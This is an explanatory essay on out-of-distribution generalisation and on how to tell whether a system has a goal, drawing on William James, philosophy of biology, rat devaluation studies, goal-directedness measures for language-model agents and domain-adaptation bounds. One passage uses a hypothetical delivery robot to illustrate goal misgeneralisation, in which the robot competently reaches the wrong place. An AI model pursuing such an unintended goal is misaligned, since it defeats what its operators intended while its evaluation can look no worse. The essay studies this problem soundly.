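# Out-of-distribution generalisation in adaptive systems: reaching goals when internal parts or environments change

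## Reaching the same end by different means

Out-of-distribution generalisation is success under conditions outside a system's history. The phrase comes from machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The examples form a distribution, meaning a range of cases, some common and some rare. A case outside that range is "out of distribution", or OOD. For an image classifier trained only on daylight photographs, a picture taken at night is OOD.

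Biologists study how bodies keep working after injury, and roboticists study much the same ability in machines that keep working after a fault. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) bring the two vocabularies together. They characterise intelligence as solving problems in many ways, including ways in which the solver had no direct training, and connect this with what machine learning researchers mean by "out of distribution". In their everyday example, a thirsty person can open a refrigerator, ask a waiter, buy a bottle or drink from a river. If stranded on a desert island, the same person might light a fire to attract a passing ship, which few people have ever done to get water.

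### Filings, bubbles and frogs

This idea is much older than machine learning. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, William James (1918) compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo seeking Juliet. The filings fly straight to the magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never travel round its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall is built between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it ends at the magnet depends on circumstances, whereas Romeo's goal is fixed and his path can change without limit.

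James's second comparison was between air bubbles and a live frog. Bubbles released at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If someone inverts a jar of water over the bubbles, they stay trapped under its base, although a short descent towards the rim would free them. A frog in the same position explores until it goes down, finds the rim and comes up outside the jar.

The frog has to move down, away from the air, before it can reach it, as Romeo may have to walk away from Juliet to find a gate. Both detours fit the description of intelligence in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) as competence at moving through a space towards desirable regions without getting trapped in local minima. The filings at the card are stuck in a local minimum, a spot from which every small step makes matters worse, although a better spot exists farther off.

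In all these cases the obstacle lies outside the animal, but James also described experiments in which physiologists altered the animal itself. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would wave the stump in the air and leave the left leg still. James noted that the stump does sometimes just wave. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres often still escaped from under a glass bell, and that a brainless frog with one leg sewn up would still turn over from its back, using movements very different from the usual ones.

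James reported these arguments without vouching for them, and his next chapter gives some reason for caution. It describes the wiping movements of a frog reduced to its spinal cord as almost as regular as those of a jumping-jack, the toy whose limbs jerk when someone pulls a string. The cord may simply contain a second wiping reflex, which takes over when the first one brings no relief. The frog's use of its left foot would then be an existing reflex rather than a new response.

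### The sentence credited to James

Recent writers on intelligence in cells and machines often sum all this up with the line "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) uses it as an epigraph, attributed to James. The line does not appear in the chapter with the filings and Romeo. The closest wording there is "Again the fixed end, the varying means!", which follows the frog's escape.

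The wording could appear elsewhere in the fourteen-hundred-page work, or in another of James's writings, but the variety of versions in circulation makes that less likely. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, credits James with "the ability to reach the same goal by different means", also in quotation marks. The John Templeton Foundation's *intelligence without a brain*, an article about Levin's research, attributes to James a whole sentence built from those words. By 2026 Pezzulo and Levin were more careful and called the fixed-goal version a definition "attributed to" James. Levin wrote or co-wrote three of these texts and is the subject of the fourth, so they are hardly independent evidence. Most likely, a paraphrase came to be presented as a quotation.

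Levin's paraphrase of James is fair, with one shift of meaning. James wrote that when conditions change, intelligent agents change their activity but reach the same end. But he offers this in the chapter as a criterion for the presence of "mentality", which he identifies by the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them. A scholarly *Introduction to William James* quotes the criterion in those terms. Such a criterion is either met or not, whereas Levin takes James to be defining a matter of degree. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in the lecture *How the Mind Works* (2001), had earlier presented the Romeo passage as a definition of intelligence. He read it as describing the pursuit of goals by inference from beliefs about how the world works. That reading fits Romeo well enough but fits the frog less well, since the frog found the rim by restless exploring.

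A related definition has had more influence in AI research. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* adds that nobody can fully anticipate this range, and that an intelligent agent may not be the best possible in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn. An agent can have this breadth without the change of means that James described. For example, a vehicle heavy enough to flatten every fence would reach its destination across many landscapes by the same means each time.

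### A delivery robot and the terms it needs

A hypothetical delivery robot with four wheels carries parcels round an office building and drives to a charger when its battery runs low. Throughout its training, the way to the charger led through a door on the left of a corridor, and all four wheels turned freely. One day after training, the door is on the right, and on another day it is back on the left but a wheel jams.

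The robot's *goal* is the state or outcome that it tends to bring about and returns to after disturbance. Its engineers intend that state to be sitting on the charger. Pezzulo and Levin use the word in the sense of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, where a system has a goal if it moves through some space towards a preferred state, whether or not it has any knowledge of its goals. James meant something richer, an idea of the unrealised end that helps to determine what the agent does. The cybernetic sense lets us describe flatworms, robots and people in the same terms, but it also covers very simple devices such as thermostats, so observers need tests for deciding when talk of a goal is justified.

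*Means* are the actions, parts or route by which a system reaches a goal. In this example, they are the left turn, the doorway and the four driven wheels. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the system does in each situation it perceives. Part of a policy might be "if the battery is low and the door frame is on the left, turn left", though in a trained robot the rule is usually encoded in the numerical settings of a neural network rather than written out. One policy can contain many means, and the situation determines which ones the system uses. A *perturbation* is a change imposed on the system's parts or environment.

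*History* covers everything that shaped the system before the test, including what happened before training. If an engineer once wrote a routine for driving with a jammed wheel, jammed wheels are part of the robot's history even if none occurred in training. In an organism, history includes evolution. Fields and Levin describe planarian flatworms in a solution of barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. The worms' heads degenerate, and the remaining tails then grow new heads that tolerate barium. Planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, so they could not have evolved a response specific to it. How the cells manage this is unknown. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may respond to barium's effects as a familiar kind of problem, such as the overexcitation of nerve cells, for which planarians had already evolved a remedy.

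The *training distribution* is the range of conditions in a system's history and how often each occurred. Suppose the corridor floor was dry in 99 of 100 training runs and wet in one. A wet floor is rare but still inside the distribution. A door on the right, which never came up, is *out of distribution*. Many cases are less clear, such as a door on the left but a metre farther along, and classifying them requires a formal definition of distribution shift.

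*Adaptation* is a change in the system's behaviour or make-up, after the perturbation, that restores progress towards the goal. It can be immediate or gradual. Psychologists who study human intelligence have long distinguished immediate from progressive adaptability. *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct* explains that immediate adaptability means success at the first attempt on a new task, while progressive adaptability means eventual success after long practice. Machine learning researchers call success at the first attempt, with no practice in the new condition, *zero-shot*. A robot that finds the right-hand door only on its fortieth try has still adapted, but not zero-shot.

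### Parts and surroundings

The moved door is a change in the robot's environment, and the jammed wheel is a change in its own parts. When the door moves, the robot's motor commands still have their usual effects, and only its route is out of date. When the wheel jams, the same commands produce different movements, so some of what the robot has learned about the effects of its actions is now wrong. Internal damage can also affect the parts the robot needs to detect the problem or find a solution. If its camera fails, for example, the robot loses its best way of finding out what still works.

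But whether a change counts as internal or environmental depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the navigation software, which takes in sensor readings and sends out commands, then the wheel is part of its environment, along with the doors and the floor. A worn tyre and a wet floor can produce the same slip in those readings, though only the tyre is part of the robot. The frog experiments can also be described either way. Amputation changes the frog's own body, but if the system is only the spinal cord, which the physiologists had cut off from the brain, the missing foot is a change in its environment.

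Fields and Levin redefine "environment" to include internal components as well as external objects, because each module inside an organism is surrounded by the organism's other parts. Levin also argues that the selves which pursue goals can nest, overlap and change their material during a lifetime. For example, metamorphosis rebuilds a caterpillar's brain for an entirely different body, so a boundary drawn around the caterpillar would be little use for describing the moth, yet some of the larva's memories survive in the adult.

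The distinction between internal and environmental changes is still useful, as long as whoever describes a test defines the system's boundary and uses it consistently. For the delivery robot, the natural boundary is the chassis, with the wheels, motors, battery, sensors and software inside and the corridor, doors and charger outside.

### What the robot might do

If the door has moved, the robot may still turn left at the usual place, drive into a blank wall, back off and do it again, much like the filings at the card. If a wheel has jammed, it may send its usual commands to the motors and go in circles because the dragging wheel swings it round. These failures alone don't show whether the robot ever had the charger as its goal or only had a path that used to end there. Romeo has Juliet as his goal, but in a locked cell he gets no nearer to her than the filings get to the magnet. Similarly,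 a robot that does have the goal could fail because its camera cannot see to the right, or because three wheels cannot move its weight.

The robot may instead reach the charger by using an alternative it already had. Its map might include the right-hand door from an old floor plan, and its engineers might have given it a program for limping on three wheels. To an onlooker, this looks like Romeo finding a way over the wall, but the condition may be new only to the onlooker and not to the robot's history. *Flexibility* is having several means to one goal and switching between them as conditions require. A system can be very flexible without ever succeeding at anything outside its history. The headless frog that switches to its left foot may also be using an alternative it already had.

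A robot with no such reserve may still work out a new way. It could search along the corridor until its camera picks up the opening on the right. If a front wheel drags, it could make a series of small movements, record how far each one turns it off course, and steer against the drift from then on. The relevant questions are how the robot found the new means, what it had to know beforehand, and how much time and how many collisions the search involved. Exploring as the frog did takes time and causes some collisions. Inference of the kind Pinker had in mind could avoid most of both, but only if the robot already has a fairly accurate picture of the building or of its own wheels.

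Last, the robot may navigate competently to the wrong place. It finds a wall where the left-hand door used to be, so it continues down the corridor, steers round a trolley, goes through the next door on the left and parks in a storeroom. In training, "get to the charger" and "go through a door on the left" had always led to the same spot, so even a perfect training record could not have shown the engineers which goal the robot had learned. AI researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal under new conditions. A test that only counts arrivals at the charger would give this robot the same score as the one that keeps driving into the wall.

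## How to tell that a system has a goal

An engineer who finds the delivery robot going in circles cannot tell from that alone whether it was heading for the charger. Watching the robot many times, from different starting points and after different disturbances, helps. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace this idea to mid-twentieth-century philosophers. Sommerhoff argued that a goal-directed system modifies its behaviour with respect to its target, and Braithwaite that it moves towards its goal in varied circumstances. Ernest Nagel later made two properties central. *Persistence* means returning to a path towards the goal after a deflection, and *plasticity* means finding such a path from many starting points.

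A homing torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship shows two signs of having a goal. If a passing pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. It also finds the ship whether a submarine launches it from the south or from the west.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl also has both properties. If someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back, and it ends up at the bottom from any starting point below the rim. Few people would say that the ball has a goal, but it is hard to explain why it doesn't.

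Nagel argued that the ball lacks the internal organisation needed to have a goal. When the target ship moves, the sound reaches the torpedo from a different angle, and several of the torpedo's parts respond to one another until the rudder has restored the course. The ball has no such parts. Nagel added a condition called orthogonality, meant to exclude results that follow from simple physical law. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this condition somewhat obscure. One interpretation is that the variables involved must be able to vary separately. The torpedo's rudder could sit at any angle whatever the direction of the sound, and only the machinery between them makes the two agree. The force on the ball cannot vary separately from the ball's position, because it depends directly on where the ball is on the slope.

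The biologist Ernst Mayr instead looked for a program. In his view, a goal-directed process has an endpoint at which it stops, and it follows instructions that existed before it began, such as those in DNA. The future goal therefore does not have to cause anything in the present. The ball has no program and follows only natural laws.

Nagel raised two objections to the program view: the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal, and we judge whether something has a goal without seeing its program. Okasha rejects the second because how we recognise a goal is a separate question from what it is to have one. But Okasha also doubts the program view, since genes respond to their surroundings far more than a fixed set of instructions would. In Okasha's view, no version of Nagel's own approach has managed to exclude the ball, identify a single goal for each process and allow for goals that are never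 reached, all at once.

A thermostat passes Nagel's test. Its sensor switches the heater, the heater warms the room, and the warmth changes the sensor's reading. It reaches the set temperature from a cold or mild start and restores it after someone opens a window. It has a goal in the cybernetic sense, but only one means of reaching it. If an electrician reversed the wiring so that the heater came on in warm rooms, the thermostat would drive the temperature further and further from its setting.

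A person searching for the Holy Grail has a goal in a fuller sense than the torpedo does, but an observer cannot check whether the seeker returns to the path towards the Grail, because no such path exists. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people pursue things that do not exist, and that such things cannot send out signals to correct anyone's course. Okasha gives a similar example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

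The seeker's goal must therefore lie partly inside it. Okasha prefers the view that a goal-directed system contains an inner state, conscious or not, that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. It is unclear whether this covers every supposed case, such as a tadpole growing into a frog. If it does not, Okasha thinks we should accept that supposedly goal-directed processes have little in common except that they remind us of ourselves. Psychologists have found that, from an early age, people see purposes where there are none.

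### Scoring a bacterium and a fingertip

Lee and McShea set the search for a definition aside and measured the two properties in systems that most people already agree have goals. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves the system makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion of moves that would bring it closer if the system moved at random. P is 0 for random movement and 1 for a system that never moves the wrong way. On an open line R is one half, but walls and corners change R by limiting which moves are possible.

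Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of a graph of path length against starting distance from the goal. If a system always heads straight for the goal, each extra metre of starting distance adds a metre to its path, so Q is 1. If each extra metre adds two metres to its path, Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea used recordings of *E. coli* in a channel where a chemical attractant grew more concentrated towards one end. The bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random new direction and swim on. Their straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. In one typical stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 half-second moves (52 per cent) went towards the higher concentration, giving a persistence of only 0.04. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the gradient. These figures may be too high, because Lee and McShea could include only bacteria that reached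 the line while the camera was running.

In the human test, one person moved a finger along a grid on a metal plate to find a hidden heat source, and repeated the search 40 times. On average, the person first felt warmth about four grid units, or ten centimetres, from the source. Between three and four units away, 85 of 120 moves (71 per cent) were good, compared with 44 per cent expected by chance, for a persistence of 0.48. Plasticity was only 0.18, presumably because the finger had to wander until it reached the warm area. The bacteria showed the opposite pattern, with low persistence and high plasticity, so the two properties are at least partly independent. Lee and McShea do not rank the species because the tasks were so different.

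The two measures also have no threshold above which a system counts as having a goal. A ball sinking through syrup to the bottom of a bowl would presumably score a perfect 1 on both. The method requires an observer to know where the goal is, and it assumes that the system and its relation to its surroundings stay the same throughout. An engineer could score the delivery robot before and after the wheel jams, but a single score for a run in which the wheel jams halfway would mean little.

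### Not knowing which world one is in

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defines a broader category that includes the ball. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a *target set*, a limited group of its possible configurations. It does so from anywhere in a larger group, the *basin of attraction*, even if it is perturbed along the way. For the ball, the target set is rest at the bottom and the basin is every position inside the rim. If a push sends the ball over the rim, it leaves the basin and no longer tends to move towards the bottom.

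The definition applies to a whole system, including the surroundings. For example, a corridor might move parcels to a charger only if it contains a working robot. The size of the basin of attraction indicates how much disturbance the system can absorb. But the definition also covers epidemics and runaway global warming, which people don't usually call agents.

One critic replied that agency also requires learning. An agent can steer any of a class of possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl only because someone has supplied the right bowl.

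A torpedo isn't given the ship's location in advance either, but it can steer to the ship by feedback alone, without learning. If a mechanic connected its rudder the wrong way round, however, each correction would make the error worse, as with the rewired thermostat. A system that learns could discover that its command for "left" now turns it right, and adjust. So the learning requirement matters most when a change alters what the system's own actions do, as a jammed wheel does for the delivery robot.

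### Changing the rules

Two systems can show identical observed behaviour and still differ in whether they have a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly and make the same moves. One reads the rules and the board, then uses minimax, a method that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a prepared table of moves.

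Suppose the rules of tic-tac-toe are reversed so that three in a row loses. A minimax program still plays perfectly, but a program that looks up its moves in a table still makes the moves that won under the old rules, and now loses to almost anyone. For Shah, saying that a system pursues a goal is a way of predicting what it will do in new circumstances, and here that prediction holds only for the minimax program.

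The minimax program has an advantage, however, because it reads the new rules. If its programmer had written the old rules into the code, it would lose just as badly, no matter how far ahead it looked. A change of conditions can therefore reveal a goal only if the system receives information about the change or can discover it.

One reply to Shah was that a goal did play a part when someone worked out which moves to put in the table. Shah agreed, but noted that this goal need not be inside the program. Evolution can similarly give an animal a ready-made rule. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. According to experiments that Okasha cites, they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they appear to plan the route. A detour like Romeo's is thus good evidence of a goal only if the animal does not already have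 a rule that produces the detour.

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists have the same problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may simply set off a habit. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported a way to separate the two, now known as outcome devaluation. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it worked:

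1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters let some of the rats eat pellets and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. After several such pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. In a comparison group, the illness did not follow the pellets.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

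The absence of pellets in the last step matters because a rat that received them could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and even a habit would have faded. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were now bad.

*Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that moderately trained rats press the lever less after the food is devalued, whereas extensively trained rats keep pressing. With enough training, pressing seems to change from a means to food into something more like an entry in a lookup table. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a contrary finding, so this change may not always occur.

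A rat can also fail the test because it lacks information. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in a set order, for a sugar solution. One bout of illness right after the session reduced the second action but not the first. In another experiment, the first action also declined if the rats had tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test, which presumably let them discover that they no longer liked it.

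Devaluation changes the value of the outcome but not how to get it. Dickinson therefore set a second criterion, that the animal must be sensitive to whether its action still causes the outcome. If the food starts to depend on the chain instead of the lever, the rat must be able to learn that. Okasha considers this too strict a condition for having a goal, which seems right, since an animal can want food without being able to work out a new way to get it. But this criterion is more relevant to the delivery robot, because moving the door changes how to reach the charger without changing the charger's value.

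*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how researchers could run a devaluation test on an AI agent. Unlike rats, language models are trained on text that includes accounts of how people behave in psychological tests, so a model may produce the expected result just by imitating those accounts. Schulz and Scheuber consider this less of a worry when the effect comes from the outcomes of the agent's own actions and isn't described in any text.

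### A score based on prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

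The candidate goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. The next step is to model how something pursuing U would behave at every level of competence. At each level MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that still achieves a given average utility, so that the model assumes as little as possible. For a single decision, this policy chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

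exp(β · E[U | a, s])

E[U | a, s] is the average utility that follows from the action, and β represents competence. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes more and more likely. The score uses whichever β predicts the observed behaviour best:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log πᵦ(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here πᵦ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to the action the system takes at step t, and n is the number of available actions. The sum covers all steps, and the outer E is an average over the system's actual behaviour.

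Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability (using natural logarithms) is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing, the average is log 0.5, or −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because β can be negative.

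An easy goal yields a lower score. In a simulated grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal area from one square to as many as four, and the score of the best policy fell. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success at it is weaker evidence of a goal. For the same reason, the score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect.

For OOD generalisation, MEG's main limitation is that it describes behaviour only under the observed conditions. The lookup table and the minimax program would get identical scores until the rules changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that interventions might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that coincide with them only in familiar conditions.

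### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering about is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random and purposeful behaviour look the same in both cases, and maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) gives a score of zero. This is only a minor problem for MEG if we read the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do, because the mouse may well want cheese even though its behaviour in an empty grid cannot show it.

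A stronger objection is that the same behaviour can fit many descriptions of the goal, some finer than others. The mouse's runs fit the goals of eating cheese, eating this particular piece, reaching something yellow and staving off hunger. An experimenter can test between any two of these, for example by offering a yellow block that is not cheese, but other candidates will always remain. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

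They are right that the choice of candidate goals matters. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed if taking its own actions is allowed as a goal. The score is not fully objective, because it depends on which candidate goals the experimenter lists. But once the experimenter has chosen that list and the test conditions, which candidate best predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact, so the score is not merely "in the eye of the beholder".

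Researchers can also look for a goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The failure of one method on small networks is weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that networks do not encode goals directly.

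In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with activations, the values a network computes as it works. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. The researchers then trained a second network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, and this network labelled about 70 per cent of the squares correctly.

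This let them judge each move against the map that the model appeared to hold. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best available on the reconstructed one. So many failures seem to come from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal, and the team could not have distinguished the two from behaviour alone. The evidence is still correlational, because the team had only limited success in changing the model's moves by altering its activations.

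In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues measured goal-directedness separately from ability, without examining the models' internals. They first estimated what a model could do in controlled settings, then compared its behaviour on a task with the best it could have achieved with those abilities. Arghal and colleagues summarise the results as showing that goal-directedness in this sense was distinct from performance and carried over between tasks. A model's preferences are a less reliable guide to what it will pursue. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a consistent gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, though not the most advanced ones of the time.

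In another grid test, Arghal and colleagues added a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal square did not fully override this association.

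## What counts as outside the training distribution

Whether a door one metre further along the wall is out of distribution (OOD) for the delivery robot depends on the definition. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) counts a problem as OOD if there is any statistical difference between training and test. If a translation program learns from United Nations documents, other UN documents are in-distribution, but users' own texts are OOD even if they differ only in using certain words more often. By this strict standard, a door moved by a centimetre is OOD, and so is a rainy month, because wet floors were rare in training.

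The rainy month is not out of distribution in the narrower sense used so far, which requires conditions that training did not cover at all. Researchers also disagree about whether an OOD learner must cope with any new task or only with one specified in advance, as Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*. Under any of these definitions, it helps to know which part of the distribution has changed.

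### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the robot has a program that looks at a patch of floor and predicts whether the wheels will slip. Its training data consist of 100 patches, 20 shiny and 80 dull. Sixteen of the shiny patches and four of the dull ones are slippery. The best rule it can learn is to treat shiny patches as slippery and dull ones as safe, which is wrong for eight patches.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome given an input stays the same. The robot moves to a building with more polished stone, where 60 patches in 100 are shiny. Shiny patches are still slippery 80 per cent of the time and dull ones 5 per cent, so 50 in 100 patches are now slippery.

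In *label shift*, the mix of outcomes changes, but each outcome looks the same as it did in training. A leaking roof makes 60 patches in 100 slippery. As in training, 80 per cent of slippery patches and 5 per cent of safe ones are shiny. So 48 of the 50 shiny patches are slippery, and so are 12 of the 50 dull ones.

In *concept shift*, the relationship between input and outcome changes. For example, a caretaker coats the shiny areas with a glossy non-slip varnish. There are still 20 shiny patches, but only one is slippery.

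| | Shiny patches | Slippery patches | Slippery among shiny | Slippery among dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 20 | 80% | 5% |
| Covariate shift | 60 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| Label shift | 50 | 60 | 96% | 24% |
| Concept shift | 20 | 5 | 5% | 5% |

Label shift also changes what an input implies, since a dull patch is now slippery 24 per cent of the time, but an engineer who knows the new proportion of slippery patches can calculate the correction. The varnish is harder to deal with because the robot's camera records the same mix of floors as before. The robot can detect the change only by driving over a shiny patch and not slipping.

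### When the system acts

An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, unlike a floor classifier's predictions. Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. To describe a family of tasks, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds a *context*, a set of values that stays fixed during a run and determines where the agent starts, what it perceives, what its actions do and what earns a reward. Only the list of available actions is the same in every context.

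The robot's context could include the friction in each wheel as well as the position of the door, so the body and the world are described in the same way. In this formalism, however, the context must stay fixed during a run. If a wheel jams halfway down the corridor, an engineer has to treat the wheel's condition as part of the changing state instead.

A policy can be tested in contexts other than those it was trained in. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy trained under varying friction and gravity. In some runs friction is between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in others gravity is between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is *interpolation*, because it lies within the trained contexts. A test with both at 0.5 is a *new combination* of values that appeared only separately in training. A test with friction at 0.2 requires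 *extrapolation*, because that value is outside the trained range.

The survey also defines new combinations geometrically, as points inside the smallest convex shape that encloses all the training contexts. This does not quite fit its own example, where the training contexts form an L, the enclosing shape is a triangle, and the point with both values at 0.5 lies outside it. The simpler definition, values seen separately but never together, is more useful for damaged bodies and machines, where many factors have no natural order, so a fault such as a jammed front left wheel does not lie halfway between two others.

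The difficulty of a test also depends on whether the factors that change are ordered. Kirk and colleagues rank four kinds of test from easiest to hardest: interpolation along an ordered scale, new combinations that involve an unordered factor, extrapolation along an ordered scale, and new values of an unordered factor. They see no reason to expect standard training methods to succeed at extrapolation without prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or some adaptation in the new context.

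If the robot has trained with doors two metres and eight metres along the wall, a door at five metres requires interpolation and a door at twelve requires extrapolation. If it has trained with only one door position, even a one-metre move is extrapolation, though a mild one. How new a condition is also depends partly on how the system represents it. A door on the right is a completely new value if the robot records only "left" or "right", but is further along a familiar scale if the robot records the door's direction as an angle.

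### What a guarantee requires

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when conditions change. They call the training conditions the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. For any rule h that the system could learn,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left-hand side is the rule's error rate in the target, which is what we want to know. The first term on the right is its error rate in the source.

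The second term is half the *divergence* between the source and the target. Any two rules the system could have learned disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules. This gap matters because two rules that give the same answers throughout training may give different answers in the new conditions, and the training data give no basis for choosing between them.

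The last term, λ, is the lowest total error across the source and the target that any single rule available to the system can achieve. The rule that achieves it is the best joint predictor, h*. If λ is large, no available rule does well on both the source and the target.

The proof takes three steps:

1. In the target, h makes mistakes at most as often as h* does, plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
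2. That rate of disagreement is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus half the divergence.
3. In the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their error rates there.

In the floor example, the learned rule has an error rate of 8 per cent on the old floor, which is the source, and 14 per cent on the new one, which has more polished stone. Two rules that differ only on shiny patches disagree on 20 per cent of the old floor and 60 per cent of the new one, so half the divergence is 40 points. The learned rule is also the best joint predictor, so λ is the sum of its two error rates, 22 points. Adding 8, 40 and 22 gives a bound of 70 per cent on the new floor, far above the actual rate of 14 per cent, so a large bound does not mean that the rule will fail.

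With the non-slip varnish, the mix of shiny and dull patches has not changed, so the divergence is zero. The best joint predictor now ignores shine and classifies every patch as safe, with errors of 20 per cent in the source and 5 per cent in the target, so λ is 25 per cent. The bound is 8 + 0 + 25, or 33 per cent, and all of its increase over the source error comes from λ. The learned rule's actual error rate is 23 per cent.

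An engineer can estimate the divergence without knowing any outcomes in the target. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The more mistakes it makes, the more alike the two sets are. Using a finite sample adds a term to the bound, which shrinks as the sample grows. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target. A system facing a new condition for the first time has none, so it has to assume that some rule works in both the source and the target.

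A better learning method cannot remove the need for such assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered every method that learns from labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They examined three assumptions: that the source and target inputs are similar, that one rule does well on both, and that the shift is purely covariate. If either of the first two is missing, the other two together do not guarantee success.

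Suppose the robot trained only on bare floors and the next building is fully carpeted. Carpet could be slippery or safe, and the training data and unlabelled pictures of carpet would be identical in either case. Any method must therefore make the same prediction in both cases and be wrong in one. The shift is purely covariate in both cases, since the relationship between floor type and safety is the same in each building, but this doesn't help the robot because it never learned whether carpet is safe.

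A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target. Ben David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and makes it much worse on the other.

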